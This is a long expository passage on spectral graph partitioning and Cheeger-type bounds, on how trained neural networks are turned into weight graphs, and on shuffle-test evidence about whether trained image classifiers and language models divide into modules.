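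The third-smallest eigenvalue, λ3, helps explain when the algorithm does well. Kwok, Lau and colleagues proved in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality* that, for any k ≥ 2, a search over thresholds finds a cut whose conductance is at most a constant times kλ2/√λk, where λk is the k-th smallest eigenvalue. If λ3 is large, as it is for the triangles, the conductance is roughly proportional to λ2 instead of its square root. In a long chain, λ3 is only about four times λ2, so λ2/√λ3 is about √λ2/2 and the bound is again proportional to √λ2.

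### The unnormalised version

For the unnormalised Laplacian, the bound needs an extra factor. Perera and Mizoguchi quote a version by Mohar for graphs whose edges all have weight 1:

λ2/2 ≤ i ≤ √((2Δ − λ2)λ2)

Here Δ is the largest degree, and i is the lowest ratio, over all cuts, of cut edges to nodes on the smaller side. A single node with many edges can make the upper limit on i too loose to be useful. A star with 100 outer nodes has an unnormalised λ2 of 1 and an i of 1, but the upper limit on i is 14.1. For the same star, the normalised bound puts φ, which is 1, between 0.5 and 1.41.

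Dodziuk's original estimate had the same weakness. According to the survey *Intrinsic metrics on graphs* (2014), it becomes trivial when there is no limit on the degrees. Two years after Dodziuk's estimate, Dodziuk and Kendall removed the problem by using the normalised Laplacian, which became more popular for this kind of work.

### When the Fiedler vector misses the best cut

The guarantee applies to the best threshold, not to the split by sign. Guattery and Miller's cockroach graph, a ladder with no rungs at one end, shows the difference. Perera and Mizoguchi proved that normalised bisection, like the unnormalised version, cuts this graph lengthwise when the part without rungs is twice as long as the part with them. With ten rungs, the sign split cuts all ten and has a conductance of 0.147, above the Cheeger bound √(2λ2) of 0.077. A different threshold on the same vector detaches one of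 the loose rails by cutting a single edge, for a conductance of 0.026.

In other graphs, every threshold gives a poor cut. *Cheeger's Inequality* describes two rings of n nodes each, with edges of weight 1 around the rings and an edge of weight 100/n² from each node to its counterpart in the other ring. The best cut separates the rings and has a conductance of about 0.00005 when n is 1,000. But a vector that changes gradually around both rings has a lower penalty than one that changes between them, so the Fiedler vector gives counterparts the same entry. The best threshold then cuts both rings in half, with a conductance of 0.002, which is 40 times worse. This is still within the Cheeger bound of √(2λ2), which is about 0.006.

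Guattery and Miller built a family of graphs with the same fault and no light edges. They started with two branching trees, with m nodes in total, and joined the roots by a single edge. They then placed ℓ copies in a row and joined each node to its counterparts in the neighbouring copies. Separating the two trees in every copy cuts ℓ edges, while cutting across the row cuts m edges. The λ2 of the joined trees shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and that of a row of ℓ copies in proportion to 1/ℓ². If ℓ is a suitable multiple of √m, the row has the lower eigenvalue, so bisection cuts across it even though this cuts far more edges.

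Lang's *Fixing two weaknesses of the Spectral Method* reports that spectral bisection removes on the order of n^(2/3) edges in these graphs of n nodes, while the best cut removes on the order of n^(1/3). For a million nodes, that is roughly 10,000 edges against 100. The conductance of the spectral cut is then roughly the square root of the best conductance, which is the worst the Cheeger bound allows, up to constant factors.

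Even when the Fiedler vector is a good guide to where to cut, splitting the nodes at a threshold may miss the best cut. Lang tested a graph of 324,800 nodes made from a picture of clouds over mountains, and scored each cut by the number of severed edges divided by the number of nodes on the smaller side. The best threshold scored 0.00268, and 100 runs of a local search that moved nodes across the cut improved this to 0.00232. Lang then fixed only the nodes at the two ends of the Fiedler ordering and used a maximum-flow algorithm to find the lightest cut between them. The algorithm could assign the nodes in the middle to either side, and it found a cut that scored 0.00138.

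Spectral partitioning has much stronger guarantees for some types of graph. Spielman and Teng (2007) showed that it finds good cuts in planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing edges) with bounded degrees, and in well-shaped meshes. Neural networks generally fall outside these classes. Even two adjacent layers of three neurons each, fully connected to each other, form a graph that isn't planar. Replacing the spectral method wouldn't remove the worst cases either, since von Luxburg notes that no efficient algorithm is known to come within a constant factor of the best balanced cut in every graph.

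A low φ also doesn't mean that only one cut is good. A ring of 100 nodes can be divided into two equal arcs in 50 ways, all with a conductance of 0.02. As with the square grid, which one the software returns is arbitrary.

### When the best cut is tiny

Conductance penalises cuts with a small side, but not always enough to prevent them. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, trace the problem to "dangling sets", which are groups of g nodes that form a tree and have a single edge to the rest of the graph. Each of the tree's g − 1 internal edges counts twice towards the volume and the outgoing edge counts once, so the volume is 2g − 1 and the conductance is 1/(2g − 1). For six nodes, the conductance is 1/11, or about 0.091.

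Suppose a graph has two equal halves that a researcher would want to find, and any two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same half and q if they are in different halves. The cut between the halves has a conductance of about q/(p + q), which is 0.111 when p is eight times q. Cutting off a dangling tree of six nodes gives a lower conductance, however large the halves are.

Such trees are common in sparse random graphs. Zhang and Rohe proved that if edges form independently and a fixed share of the nodes has only a few edges each, the expected number of dangling sets of any given size g grows in proportion to the number of nodes. They also proved that Q dangling sets produce at least Q/2 eigenvalues below 1/(g − 1) if the rest of the graph is large enough. The eigenvector for the useful division may therefore come after hundreds of others that each pick out a few nodes.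 The small gaps between these eigenvalues also slow the computation.

Their remedy, which other researchers had already proposed, is to add an edge of weight τ/N between every pair of nodes, where N is the number of nodes and τ is a setting. The conductance of a set S in the new graph is

(cut(S, T) + τ|S||T|/N) / (vol(S) + τ|S|)

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of nodes on the two sides. Take a graph of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, and set τ to 4. The conductance of the six-node tree rises from 0.091 to 0.71, because six nodes with few edges of their own now have many weak links to everything else. The conductance of the two halves rises from 0.111 to only 0.31, so separating them becomes the better cut.

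Zhang and Rohe tested the remedy on 37 real networks, the largest with about 2.4 million nodes. They removed a random half of the edges, divided each graph using the other half, and measured the conductance of the cut on the removed edges. The smaller side tended to have a few hundred nodes or fewer with the plain method, and thousands with the version that adds edges. The plain cuts had lower conductance on the edges used to find them. But on the removed edges, some of their small sides had a conductance of 1, meaning that none of those edges joined two nodes within the group, so these groups were accidents of the sample. A pruned neural network is also a sparse graph, so a low φ there could come from a handful of neurons attached by one surviving weight.

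For the remedy to work, τ has to be large compared with the degrees in the dangling sets and small compared with the degrees in the core. Zhang and Rohe say that these limits are difficult to apply in practice. They set τ to the average degree as a rule of thumb.

Besides random noise, the scoring criterion itself can cause unbalanced cuts. Lang studied a graph of 1.6 million nodes that linked Yahoo Groups to their users, and found that less balanced cuts had lower, and therefore better, scores. A separate calculation showed that no balanced cut could score as low as the best unbalanced ones, so even a perfect search for the lowest score would have returned a small piece. One response is to exclude small pieces, and *A Cheeger Inequality for Size-Specific Conductance* (2023) proves a Cheeger-type bound for cuts subject to a size requirement.

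### More than two parts

A graph has at least k disconnected parts exactly when its k-th eigenvalue, λk, is zero. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved the corresponding statement for parts that are nearly disconnected. Choose k sets of nodes that don't overlap, and note the highest conductance among them. Let ρ(k) be the lowest value this can take over all choices of k sets. Then

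λk/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ C k² √λk

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the graph or on k. A graph therefore has k sets with low conductance exactly when it has k eigenvalues near zero, for any fixed k. In the two-triangle graph, λ3 is 1.45, so any three separate sets must include one with a conductance of at least 0.72. The graph has two good parts and no good division into three.

The proof gives each node k coordinates from the first k eigenvectors, as in k-way spectral clustering. It then groups nodes by their direction from the origin. Within each group, it sorts the nodes by distance from the origin and searches over thresholds, as in ordinary bisection. The k sets need not include every node. Requiring them to raises the factor from k² to k³.

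These factors make the upper limit weak when k is large. Conductance can't exceed 1, so with k = 10 and C = 1 the limit would be informative only if λ10 were below 0.0001. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) also notes that the limit can become trivial for large k. Lee and colleagues obtained a better limit by showing that ρ(k) is at most a constant times √(λ2k log k), where λ2k is the 2k-th eigenvalue. They proved that the log k factor disappears if the gap between λ2k and λ4k is large enough, which gives some support to choosing k by looking for a gap. Their guarantee covers their own method of grouping the nodes, and it was still an open problem when they wrote whether a similar guarantee holds for k-means.

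### What the bound has to do with function

Every quantity in these theorems depends only on the edge weights, so λ2 and φ would be the same whether the matrix described neurons, pixels or roads. The bound also holds for the twin digit classifiers, whose two sides do the same job.

The graph's edge weights may also omit information that matters to the computation. If they record only the absolute values of the network's weights, reversing the sign of one weight can change the network's output without changing λ2 or φ. A sparse cut can be evidence about function only to the extent that the graph's edges reflect how neurons affect each other.

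## How is a trained network turned into a graph, and what is lost?

The theorems about cuts apply to graphs, so using them on a trained network requires choosing what counts as a node and how much weight to give each edge. Filan and colleagues made these choices for multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks, using only the networks' weights. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) reused their construction with small additions.

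### From weights to edges

For a multilayer perceptron, building the weight graph takes three steps:

1. Make a node for every neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs.
2. Join each pair of neurons in adjacent layers by an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them.
3. Drop every neuron that has no nonzero weights left.

The third step is necessary because pruning can remove all of a neuron's connections. A neuron left with incoming weights but no outgoing ones stays in the graph, although it can no longer affect the output.

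Filan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits. Each network took images of 28 by 28 pixels and had four hidden layers, each with 256 neurons, and ten outputs. The graph of such a network has at most 1,818 nodes and 399,872 edges, or about 40,000 edges after pruning.

In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels. A small grid of weights, often three by three, connects each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the edge weight is the grid's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. A grid with rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1), which responds to vertical boundaries in the image, has an L1 norm of 8, the same as a grid with 8/9 in every position, which blurs the image. Filan and colleagues found similar results with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. They left the input layer and the final fully connected layers out of their convolutional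 graphs.

Many of these networks also use batch normalisation, which standardises a channel's total, dividing it by its standard deviation σ over a batch of examples, and then multiplies it by a learned factor γ. The construction accounts for this by multiplying the incoming weights by γ/σ, where σ is a running estimate stored with the trained network. The correction matters because, with batch normalisation, the raw size of the incoming weights does not affect the output, as Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neural Mechanics*. Doubling those weights also doubles σ, so the output and the corrected edge weights stay the same.

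ResNets need one more decision, because their skip connections also send a layer's output directly to a later layer. Hod and colleagues treat a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons, so a clustering can put the same unit on both sides of a cut.

### What the graph leaves out

Spectral bisection needs a symmetric matrix without negative entries, so the graph loses the direction and sign of the connections. The graph also lacks any information that the weight matrices don't contain.

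- Sign: if two neurons always have equal activations and feed a third with weights 5 and −5, their effects cancel, but the graph has two heavy edges.
- Direction: two neurons in the same layer that read the same inputs have strong two-step links, although neither can affect the other.
- Biases: a neuron whose bias is so negative that it never activates keeps all its edges.
- Nonlinearity: a ReLU neuron passes on changes in its inputs when its total is positive and blocks them when it is negative, but its edges have the same weight in both cases.
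- Which inputs occur: the corner pixels are black in every handwritten digit, so their weights never matter, yet their edges count like any others.

### One function, many graphs

A further problem with ReLU networks is that different edge weights can produce the same function. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change what the network computes. Kunin and colleagues call this a rescale symmetry. A network with 1,024 hidden neurons has 1,024 such factors, one for each neuron, and changing any of them changes the graph's edge weights.

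Suppose part A of a network reaches part B through a single neuron, with a weight of 1 going in and a weight of 1 coming out. Choosing c = 0.01 changes these weights to 0.01 and 100. If A sends the value 3, the neuron's activation falls from 3 to 0.03, but B still receives 3. A's influence on B is unchanged, but a cut just before the neuron now severs a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. If A and B would each have a volume of 100 without this link, the conductance of the cut falls from 0.0099 to 0.0001.

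Choosing c = 100 has the same effect, but the light edge now comes after the neuron. The lowest-weight cut through the neuron severs the edge with the smaller weight, c or 1/c, and this smaller weight is largest when c = 1. So rescaling can make the link look arbitrarily weak, but never stronger than when the two weights are equal.

The same rescaling works on a whole layer. Take a network with two hidden layers and a total weight of 100 between each pair of adjacent layers. A cut between the two hidden layers has a conductance of 0.33. Multiplying all the weights into the second hidden layer by 0.01, and all the weights out of it by 100, lowers this to 0.005. Smaller factors bring both the conductance and λ2 closer to zero, since λ2 is at most twice the conductance. Any ReLU network with at least two hidden layers therefore has a version that computes the same function but has a very sparse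 cut, so the function alone doesn't determine φ or λ2.

Filan and colleagues met this problem when they tried to make networks easier to divide by adding the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the Laplacian to the training loss as a penalty. Training could then lower the penalty by rescaling neurons, which would not make the network "any more modular in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a combined L2 norm of √2. They chose that value to keep the benefits of He initialisation, a common way of setting the starting weights. Both versions of the neuron between A and B then end up with a weight of √2 going in and 0.71 coming out, so they give the same graph.

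The rule removes the ambiguity by convention. It gives every neuron incoming weights of the same norm and moves all the differences in importance to the outgoing weights. A nearly useless neuron then looks strongly connected to the neurons that feed it and almost disconnected from the ones it feeds. Fixing the outgoing norm instead would reverse this. Filan and colleagues used the rule only when training with the eigenvalue penalty. For their other networks, they built the graph from the trained weights without rescaling them.

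### Does training balance the weights by itself?

Extreme rescalings may be rare in practice, because many networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to penalising the sum of squared weights. That sum is about 10,000 for weights of 0.01 and 100, but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so weight decay strongly favours the balanced version.

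*PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the general statement, the Neural Balance Theorem. If a network represents its function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the incoming and outgoing weights of every ReLU neuron have equal L2 norms. To see why, suppose these norms are |w| and |v|. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes their contribution to the sum to c²|w|² + |v|²/c², which is smallest when c² = |v|/|w|. Both norms are then √(|w||v|). The theorem also covers the channels of convolutional networks.

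This describes the ideal end point, and real training may stop well before it. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, analysed gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no weight decay. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in the direction of rescaling. For every hidden neuron, |w|² − |v|² therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, and any initial imbalance remains.

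Du and colleagues note that common initialisation schemes start with small differences between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight norms, but the differences can be substantial where the layers change width. He initialisation gives each of a neuron's n incoming weights a variance of 2/n. In a network with 256 neurons in the last hidden layer and ten outputs, each neuron in that layer starts with an incoming norm of about 1.41 and an outgoing norm of about 0.28.

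Kunin and colleagues added weight decay and steps of realistic size. If r is the rate of decay and t is the training time, then

|w(t)|² − |v(t)|² = e^(−2rt) × (|w(0)|² − |v(0)|²) + a term for the size of the steps

The first part shrinks during training, and only 14% of the initial difference is left when rt = 1. The last term depends on the gradients and can have either sign. The formula closely matched measurements on a VGG-16 convolutional network trained to classify small photographs. When weight decay was strong enough, the difference between the squared norms shrank exponentially towards zero.

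How far this protects a weight graph depends on the training method. Filan and colleagues trained their multilayer perceptrons on digits in four ways, only one of which penalised squared weights. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the conservation law for plain gradient descent doesn't strictly apply. Even if a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal L2 norms, they can contribute unequally to its degree, which is a sum of absolute values. A hundred incoming weights of 0.1 have the same L2 norm as a single outgoing weight of 1, but they contribute ten times as much to the degree.

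### The residual stream has no natural neurons

In a transformer, no weight directly connects components in different layers, because they pass information through the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the stream has 768 coordinates for each token, and the weight matrices connect the components to these coordinates. The most direct way to extend the weight graph would be to make every coordinate a node.

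The difficulty is that the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, established that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes is special to the computation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out the algebra. If h is the stream at some point, written as a row, and W is a matrix that reads from it, a rotation Q changes h to hQ. Changing W to QᵀW compensates exactly:

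(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The matrices that write to the stream need a matching change. After such a rotation, a neuron that used to read one coordinate with a weight of 1 might read two coordinates with weights of 0.71 each, and it would still compute the same thing.

The hidden neurons of a multilayer perceptron can't be freely rotated in this way, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation before it would change the result. The residual stream has only addition and a normalisation step, which adjusts the stream's overall size before it enters each component. *ARO* (2026) notes that the widely used root-mean-square normalisation is compatible with rotation. The network's function then stays exactly the same, as long as the same rotation is applied to every matrix that touches the stream, from the token embedding to the final output.

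Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that, contrary to this theory, individual coordinates have special significance in trained models. They provisionally attribute this to the Adam optimiser, having ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But this doesn't make the coordinates reliable nodes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points, and found that their residual streams differed by essentially a random rotation. A graph built on the coordinates could therefore look different for each copy, even if all nine worked in the same way.

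### Choosing nodes and edges in transformers

One response is to train transformers whose coordinates are meaningful. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights remained in their sparsest models. In their graphs, the nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a component reads or writes a coordinate of the stream. Each nonzero weight is an edge, so a neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to one gives three nodes and two edges. Rotating the coordinates would generally make many of the zero weights nonzero, so the sparsity singles out one set of axes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary dense models.

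This graph exists only for models trained to have it. Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) proposes a different architecture, whose parameter matrices can be treated as a graph of neurons.

For existing models, researchers can take the stream out of the graph and join the components directly. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses attention heads, neurons and embedding matrices as nodes. If W is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and R is the matrix with which a later one reads from it, the strength of their connection is

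C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes in and the direction the other reads from. A rotation of the stream changes R and W together and leaves C as it was. For randomly oriented components C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream, so chance alone would give a C of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

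Dividing by the norms also removes the scale problem, since multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change any angle. But it discards the strength of the connection too, so a neuron that writes almost nothing to the stream gets the same C as one that writes a lot in the same direction. A sparse cut in this graph would mean that the two sides use different directions, which isn't quite the same as having little effect on each other.

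Nearly every pair of components has some coupling, so Wang also has to decide which of GPT-2 small's roughly 630 million candidate pairs count as edges. Wang keeps the couplings that stand out from the typical coupling of the same kind across the same number of layers. Comparing them with chance would exclude too few, because 47% of the couplings between heads exceed chance by at least two standard deviations. Wang's rule keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 possible edges between the 144 heads. Each pair of heads in different layers has three possible edges, because the earlier head's output can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. Queries and keys determine where the later head attends, and values determine what it copies.

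Some evidence suggests that these couplings are in use when the model runs. Among pairs of neurons with a C of at least 0.5, activations on ordinary text had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. However, a correlation doesn't show that one neuron drives the other.

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) use only attention heads as nodes. They weight each connection by the sum of the Frobenius norms of the three products RW, without dividing by the norms of R and W. This sum keeps the strength of the connection and is still unaffected by rotations of the stream. But the graph has no neurons, so it misses every route from one head to another through a multilayer perceptron. Li and colleagues compare it with a second graph, made from correlations between the heads' activity. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*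 (2026) proposes groups of heads from co-activation.

Wang divides the graph with the Louvain algorithm, which builds groups by repeatedly merging nodes, instead of with a Fiedler vector. Li and colleagues do the same, but apply the algorithm to the correlations, not the weights. In both weight-based graphs, the edges between components run from earlier layers to later ones, so anyone bisecting these graphs with the ordinary Laplacian would first have to discard the direction, as Filan and colleagues did.

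## Are trained networks easier to divide than chance predicts?

The n-cut of a trained network means little without a baseline. In 2021, Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to split image classifiers into 12 parts each and recorded the n-cuts, then did the same for copies of each network with randomly rearranged weights.

### The shuffle test

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones isn't enough to show that training organises neurons into groups. With random starting weights, the perceptrons in this study had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. After they were trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and pruned, they averaged 8.88. Pruning could have lowered the n-cut by itself, because it removed 90% of the weights, and a sparse graph is usually easier to divide than a dense one, whichever edges are missing. If every neuron kept only one or two connections, the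 graph would tend to fall into many pieces even if the connections were chosen at random. Uneven weights have a similar effect, because a few heavy edges can tie small groups of neurons together while the light edges between groups add little to the n-cut.

The shuffle test controls for both effects:

1. Randomly rearrange the entries of each layer's weight matrix.
2. Turn the result into a graph, cluster it into 12 parts and record the n-cut.
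3. Repeat until there are 50 shuffled copies (100 for the largest networks).
4. Check where the trained network's n-cut falls among those of the copies.

Each shuffled copy has the same layers as the trained network and the same weight values in each layer, including the zeros, but in a different arrangement. For convolutional networks, the shuffle rearranges the edge weights between channels. A trained network that is easier to divide than all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51, just under 0.02, the lowest possible with 50 copies.

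The shuffled copies of the pruned perceptrons had an average n-cut of 9.18. So about 1.1 of the roughly 1.4 drop in n-cut during training and pruning comes from the sparsity and the spread of weight values, and only 0.3 comes from which neurons are connected to which. That 0.3 is still about ten times the standard deviation of the shuffled n-cuts.

A weakness of this test is that shuffling doesn't preserve the neurons' degrees. If training turns some neurons into hubs with many heavy connections, the shuffled copies lose the hubs, and their n-cut may change for that reason alone. A stricter control swaps the ends of pairs of edges, so that every node keeps its number of edges. Li and colleagues include such a control for their graphs of attention-head activity.

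### What the numbers mean

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the average share of a part's connection weight that crosses its boundary.

If neurons were assigned to 12 parts at random, about 11/12 of the weight, or 0.92, would cross a boundary, for an n-cut of about 11. For the two triangles joined by a weak edge, the share is 0.016. In the pruned perceptrons, almost three quarters of a typical part's connection weight (0.74) goes to other parts, and shuffling the weights raises this share by only 2.5 percentage points, to 0.77. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Spectral clustering may miss the best division, so the lowest possible n-cuts could be somewhat smaller for both the trained networks and the shuffled copies.

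### Which networks pass the test

Filan and colleagues trained the perceptrons in four ways:

- with no additional technique;
- with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training;
- with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss;
- with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of their squares.

They trained five networks per method and tested each before and after pruning. They also tested small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows some of the results.

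| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Share of weight leaving a part | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 0.74 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 0.70 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 0.69 | 3 of 5 |
| Same, with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0.84 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0.87 | 0 of 5 |
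| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 0.53 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 0.65 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 0.34 | 1 of 1 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 0.24 | 0 of 1 (beat 99 of 100) |

Perceptrons trained without an L1 or L2 penalty passed every time, on digits and on pictures of clothing, before and after pruning. Results were similar when the algorithm divided the networks into 4, 7 or 10 parts, but no network passed when it made only two.

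Dropout tripled the gap between the pruned perceptrons and their shuffles, from 0.3 to 0.9. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* notes that one might expect the opposite, because dropout encourages each neuron to rely on many others instead of a few. Nobody has established the reason. Dropout may favor redundancy, and redundant copies of a computation, like the twin digit classifiers, can be easy to separate even though they do the same job.

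The L1 penalty reversed the result, mostly by lowering the shuffled copies' mean n-cut from 9.18 to 2.72. The study doesn't explain this, but a plausible reason is that the penalty leaves most of the weight in a few large entries. In the trained network, these may share the same neurons and form a single core. Shuffling scatters them across the layer, where they link neurons into small groups that can be separated by cutting little weight. If so, the test compares a network that has hubs with copies that have none, and failing it is weak evidence about whether the network has modules.

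With the L2 penalty, some perceptrons had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. This is the problem of tiny cuts that Zhang and Rohe described. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they thought such low values were uninformative about the bulk of the network. The L2 averages therefore exclude networks with n-cuts near zero.

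Convolutional networks did much worse. The small ones passed only 13 of 80 tests, and ten of those passes came from unpruned networks trained with the L2 penalty. None of these networks passed after pruning. The VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 passed reliably only with both dropout, which is standard for such networks, and pruning, which isn't. The training data also matter. In the 2020 version, which used four parts and 320 shuffles, only one of ten pruned perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout passed, and five had higher n-cuts than all their shuffles. With dropout, nine of ten passed.

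All six ImageNet networks had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but some of the differences are small. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318, less than 1% below the average of 6.375 for its shuffles. That gap is dozens of standard deviations only because the shuffled n-cuts vary so little. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut of the six, but it is only about 1% lower than those of its shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps the architecture, which in this case sends data through parallel branches, so the architecture accounts for nearly all of the network's divisibility.

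### What makes a trained network easier to divide?

Filan and colleagues suspected that n-cuts are low because different parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested the idea with tasks that should encourage such a split, such as the two-digit addition task. In an easier version, both halves of the image show the same digit and the answer is that digit, so there is less reason to process the halves separately.

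The digit networks clearly showed the predicted effect. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffles when the digits differed (8.46 against 9.18), but only 0.11 below when they matched (8.92 against 9.04). The effect was slight with pictures of clothing in place of digits. The gap was 0.41 for different items and 0.35 for matching ones, and the n-cut itself was higher for different items. The task was also harder with different digits than with matching ones. The pruned networks had test accuracies of 94% and 99.5% respectively, and a harder task might change the weights for reasons unrelated to a division of labour.

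The small convolutional networks received the two images in separate input channels instead of side by side. Before pruning, four of ten networks passed the shuffle test when the images came from different classes, and none of ten passed when both came from the same class. After pruning, none passed in either case.

A task with more shared structure gave a larger effect. Each network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 polynomials, each the sum of a different selection from nine terms such as x, xy² and x²y². A network could compute each term once and add up the right ones for each output. The five pruned networks averaged an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles, and all five passed. They also passed with an L1 penalty, which had reversed the result for digits.

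Filan and colleagues also tested whether training lowers the n-cut even when the network learns nothing. They trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, too many for the networks to memorise. Accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. Before pruning, the n-cuts were no lower than at the start of training, and after pruning they matched those of the shuffles (9.34 against 9.33). Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

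With only 3,000 random images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label. All ten passed the shuffle test, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15 for shuffled versions. The networks trained with dropout averaged 21% accuracy, and six of ten passed. The low n-cuts therefore depend on learning, not just on running the training algorithm.

However, the memorising networks had a slightly lower n-cut than the networks that learned to read digits (8.75 against 8.88). Random labels have none of the sub-tasks that researchers hope to find, such as detecting a loop or a vertical stroke. Different groups of neurons might have memorised different images, but that division wouldn't make the network easy to understand. Passing the shuffle test is therefore evidence that a network has learned something, but much weaker evidence that it has divided a task into meaningful pieces.

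If different regions of a network handled different types of input, a network trained on two unrelated types should be easier to divide than a network trained on either alone. This prediction failed when Filan and colleagues mixed the digits with images of vertical lines, labelled with the number of lines. The pruned networks had n-cuts of 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. The mixtures fell in between, at 7.96 when every label covered both kinds of image and 8.26 when lines and digits had separate labels. Networks trained with dropout showed the same pattern, although they generalised poorly on the lines task, with a test accuracy of only 30%. Filan and colleagues caution that the lines are an artificial dataset.

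A final shuffle test rearranged only the nonzero weights, so every copy kept the connections that survived pruning. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these copies, so the placement of large and small weights matters. But these copies were easier to divide than fully shuffled ones, especially with dropout, so pruning tends to leave a pattern of connections that is easier to divide than a random one.

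### Later evidence

Filan's 2024 dissertation cautiously restates the main conclusion that trained networks are typically easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier to divide than shuffled versions of themselves. The original study covered only image classifiers, and later studies of other networks have mostly addressed related questions instead of repeating the test.

Wang compared the strength of each connection between components in language models with the strength expected if the two components were randomly oriented. Before training, only 2–3% of connections were significantly stronger than chance, and a similar share were significantly weaker. After training, 70–89% of the connections between attention heads in seven models differed significantly from chance. In the two Pythia models whose training Wang followed, strong connections appeared within the first thousand steps,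 and unusually weak ones developed later. Both kinds are relevant to bisection because a sparse cut needs strong connections within groups and weak ones between them.

Wang also divided GPT-2 small's heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. The grouping was stable when Wang repeated the algorithm from ten random starting points, but a shuffled graph can have a stable grouping too, so this check can't replace a shuffle test. Individual connections can also differ from chance without making the whole graph easier to divide.

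Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads but was trained differently. The two models' weight-based graphs differed substantially, both in the overall strength of their connections and in how that strength changes with depth. In these models, unlike in Inception-V3, training determines much of the graph's structure.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained with random noise added to each neuron's output developed modular connections when the noise grew with the neuron's activation, but not when its size was constant. To find modules, the paper groups the neurons of one layer by the similarity of their incoming weights and chooses the number of groups from the largest gap between Laplacian eigenvalues. The result therefore applies to individual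 layers, not to divisions of a whole network.

### Are good pruned networks expanders?

Research on pruning gives a reason to expect trained networks to be hard to divide. A pruned network has to carry information from its inputs to its outputs through few connections, so it might work best if those connections leave no bottlenecks. Graphs with this property are called expanders. They have few edges, but every set of up to half the nodes has many edges leading out of it. Expanders have a large λ2, which by the Cheeger bound rules out a sparse cut, so they are about as hard to divide as sparse graphs can be.

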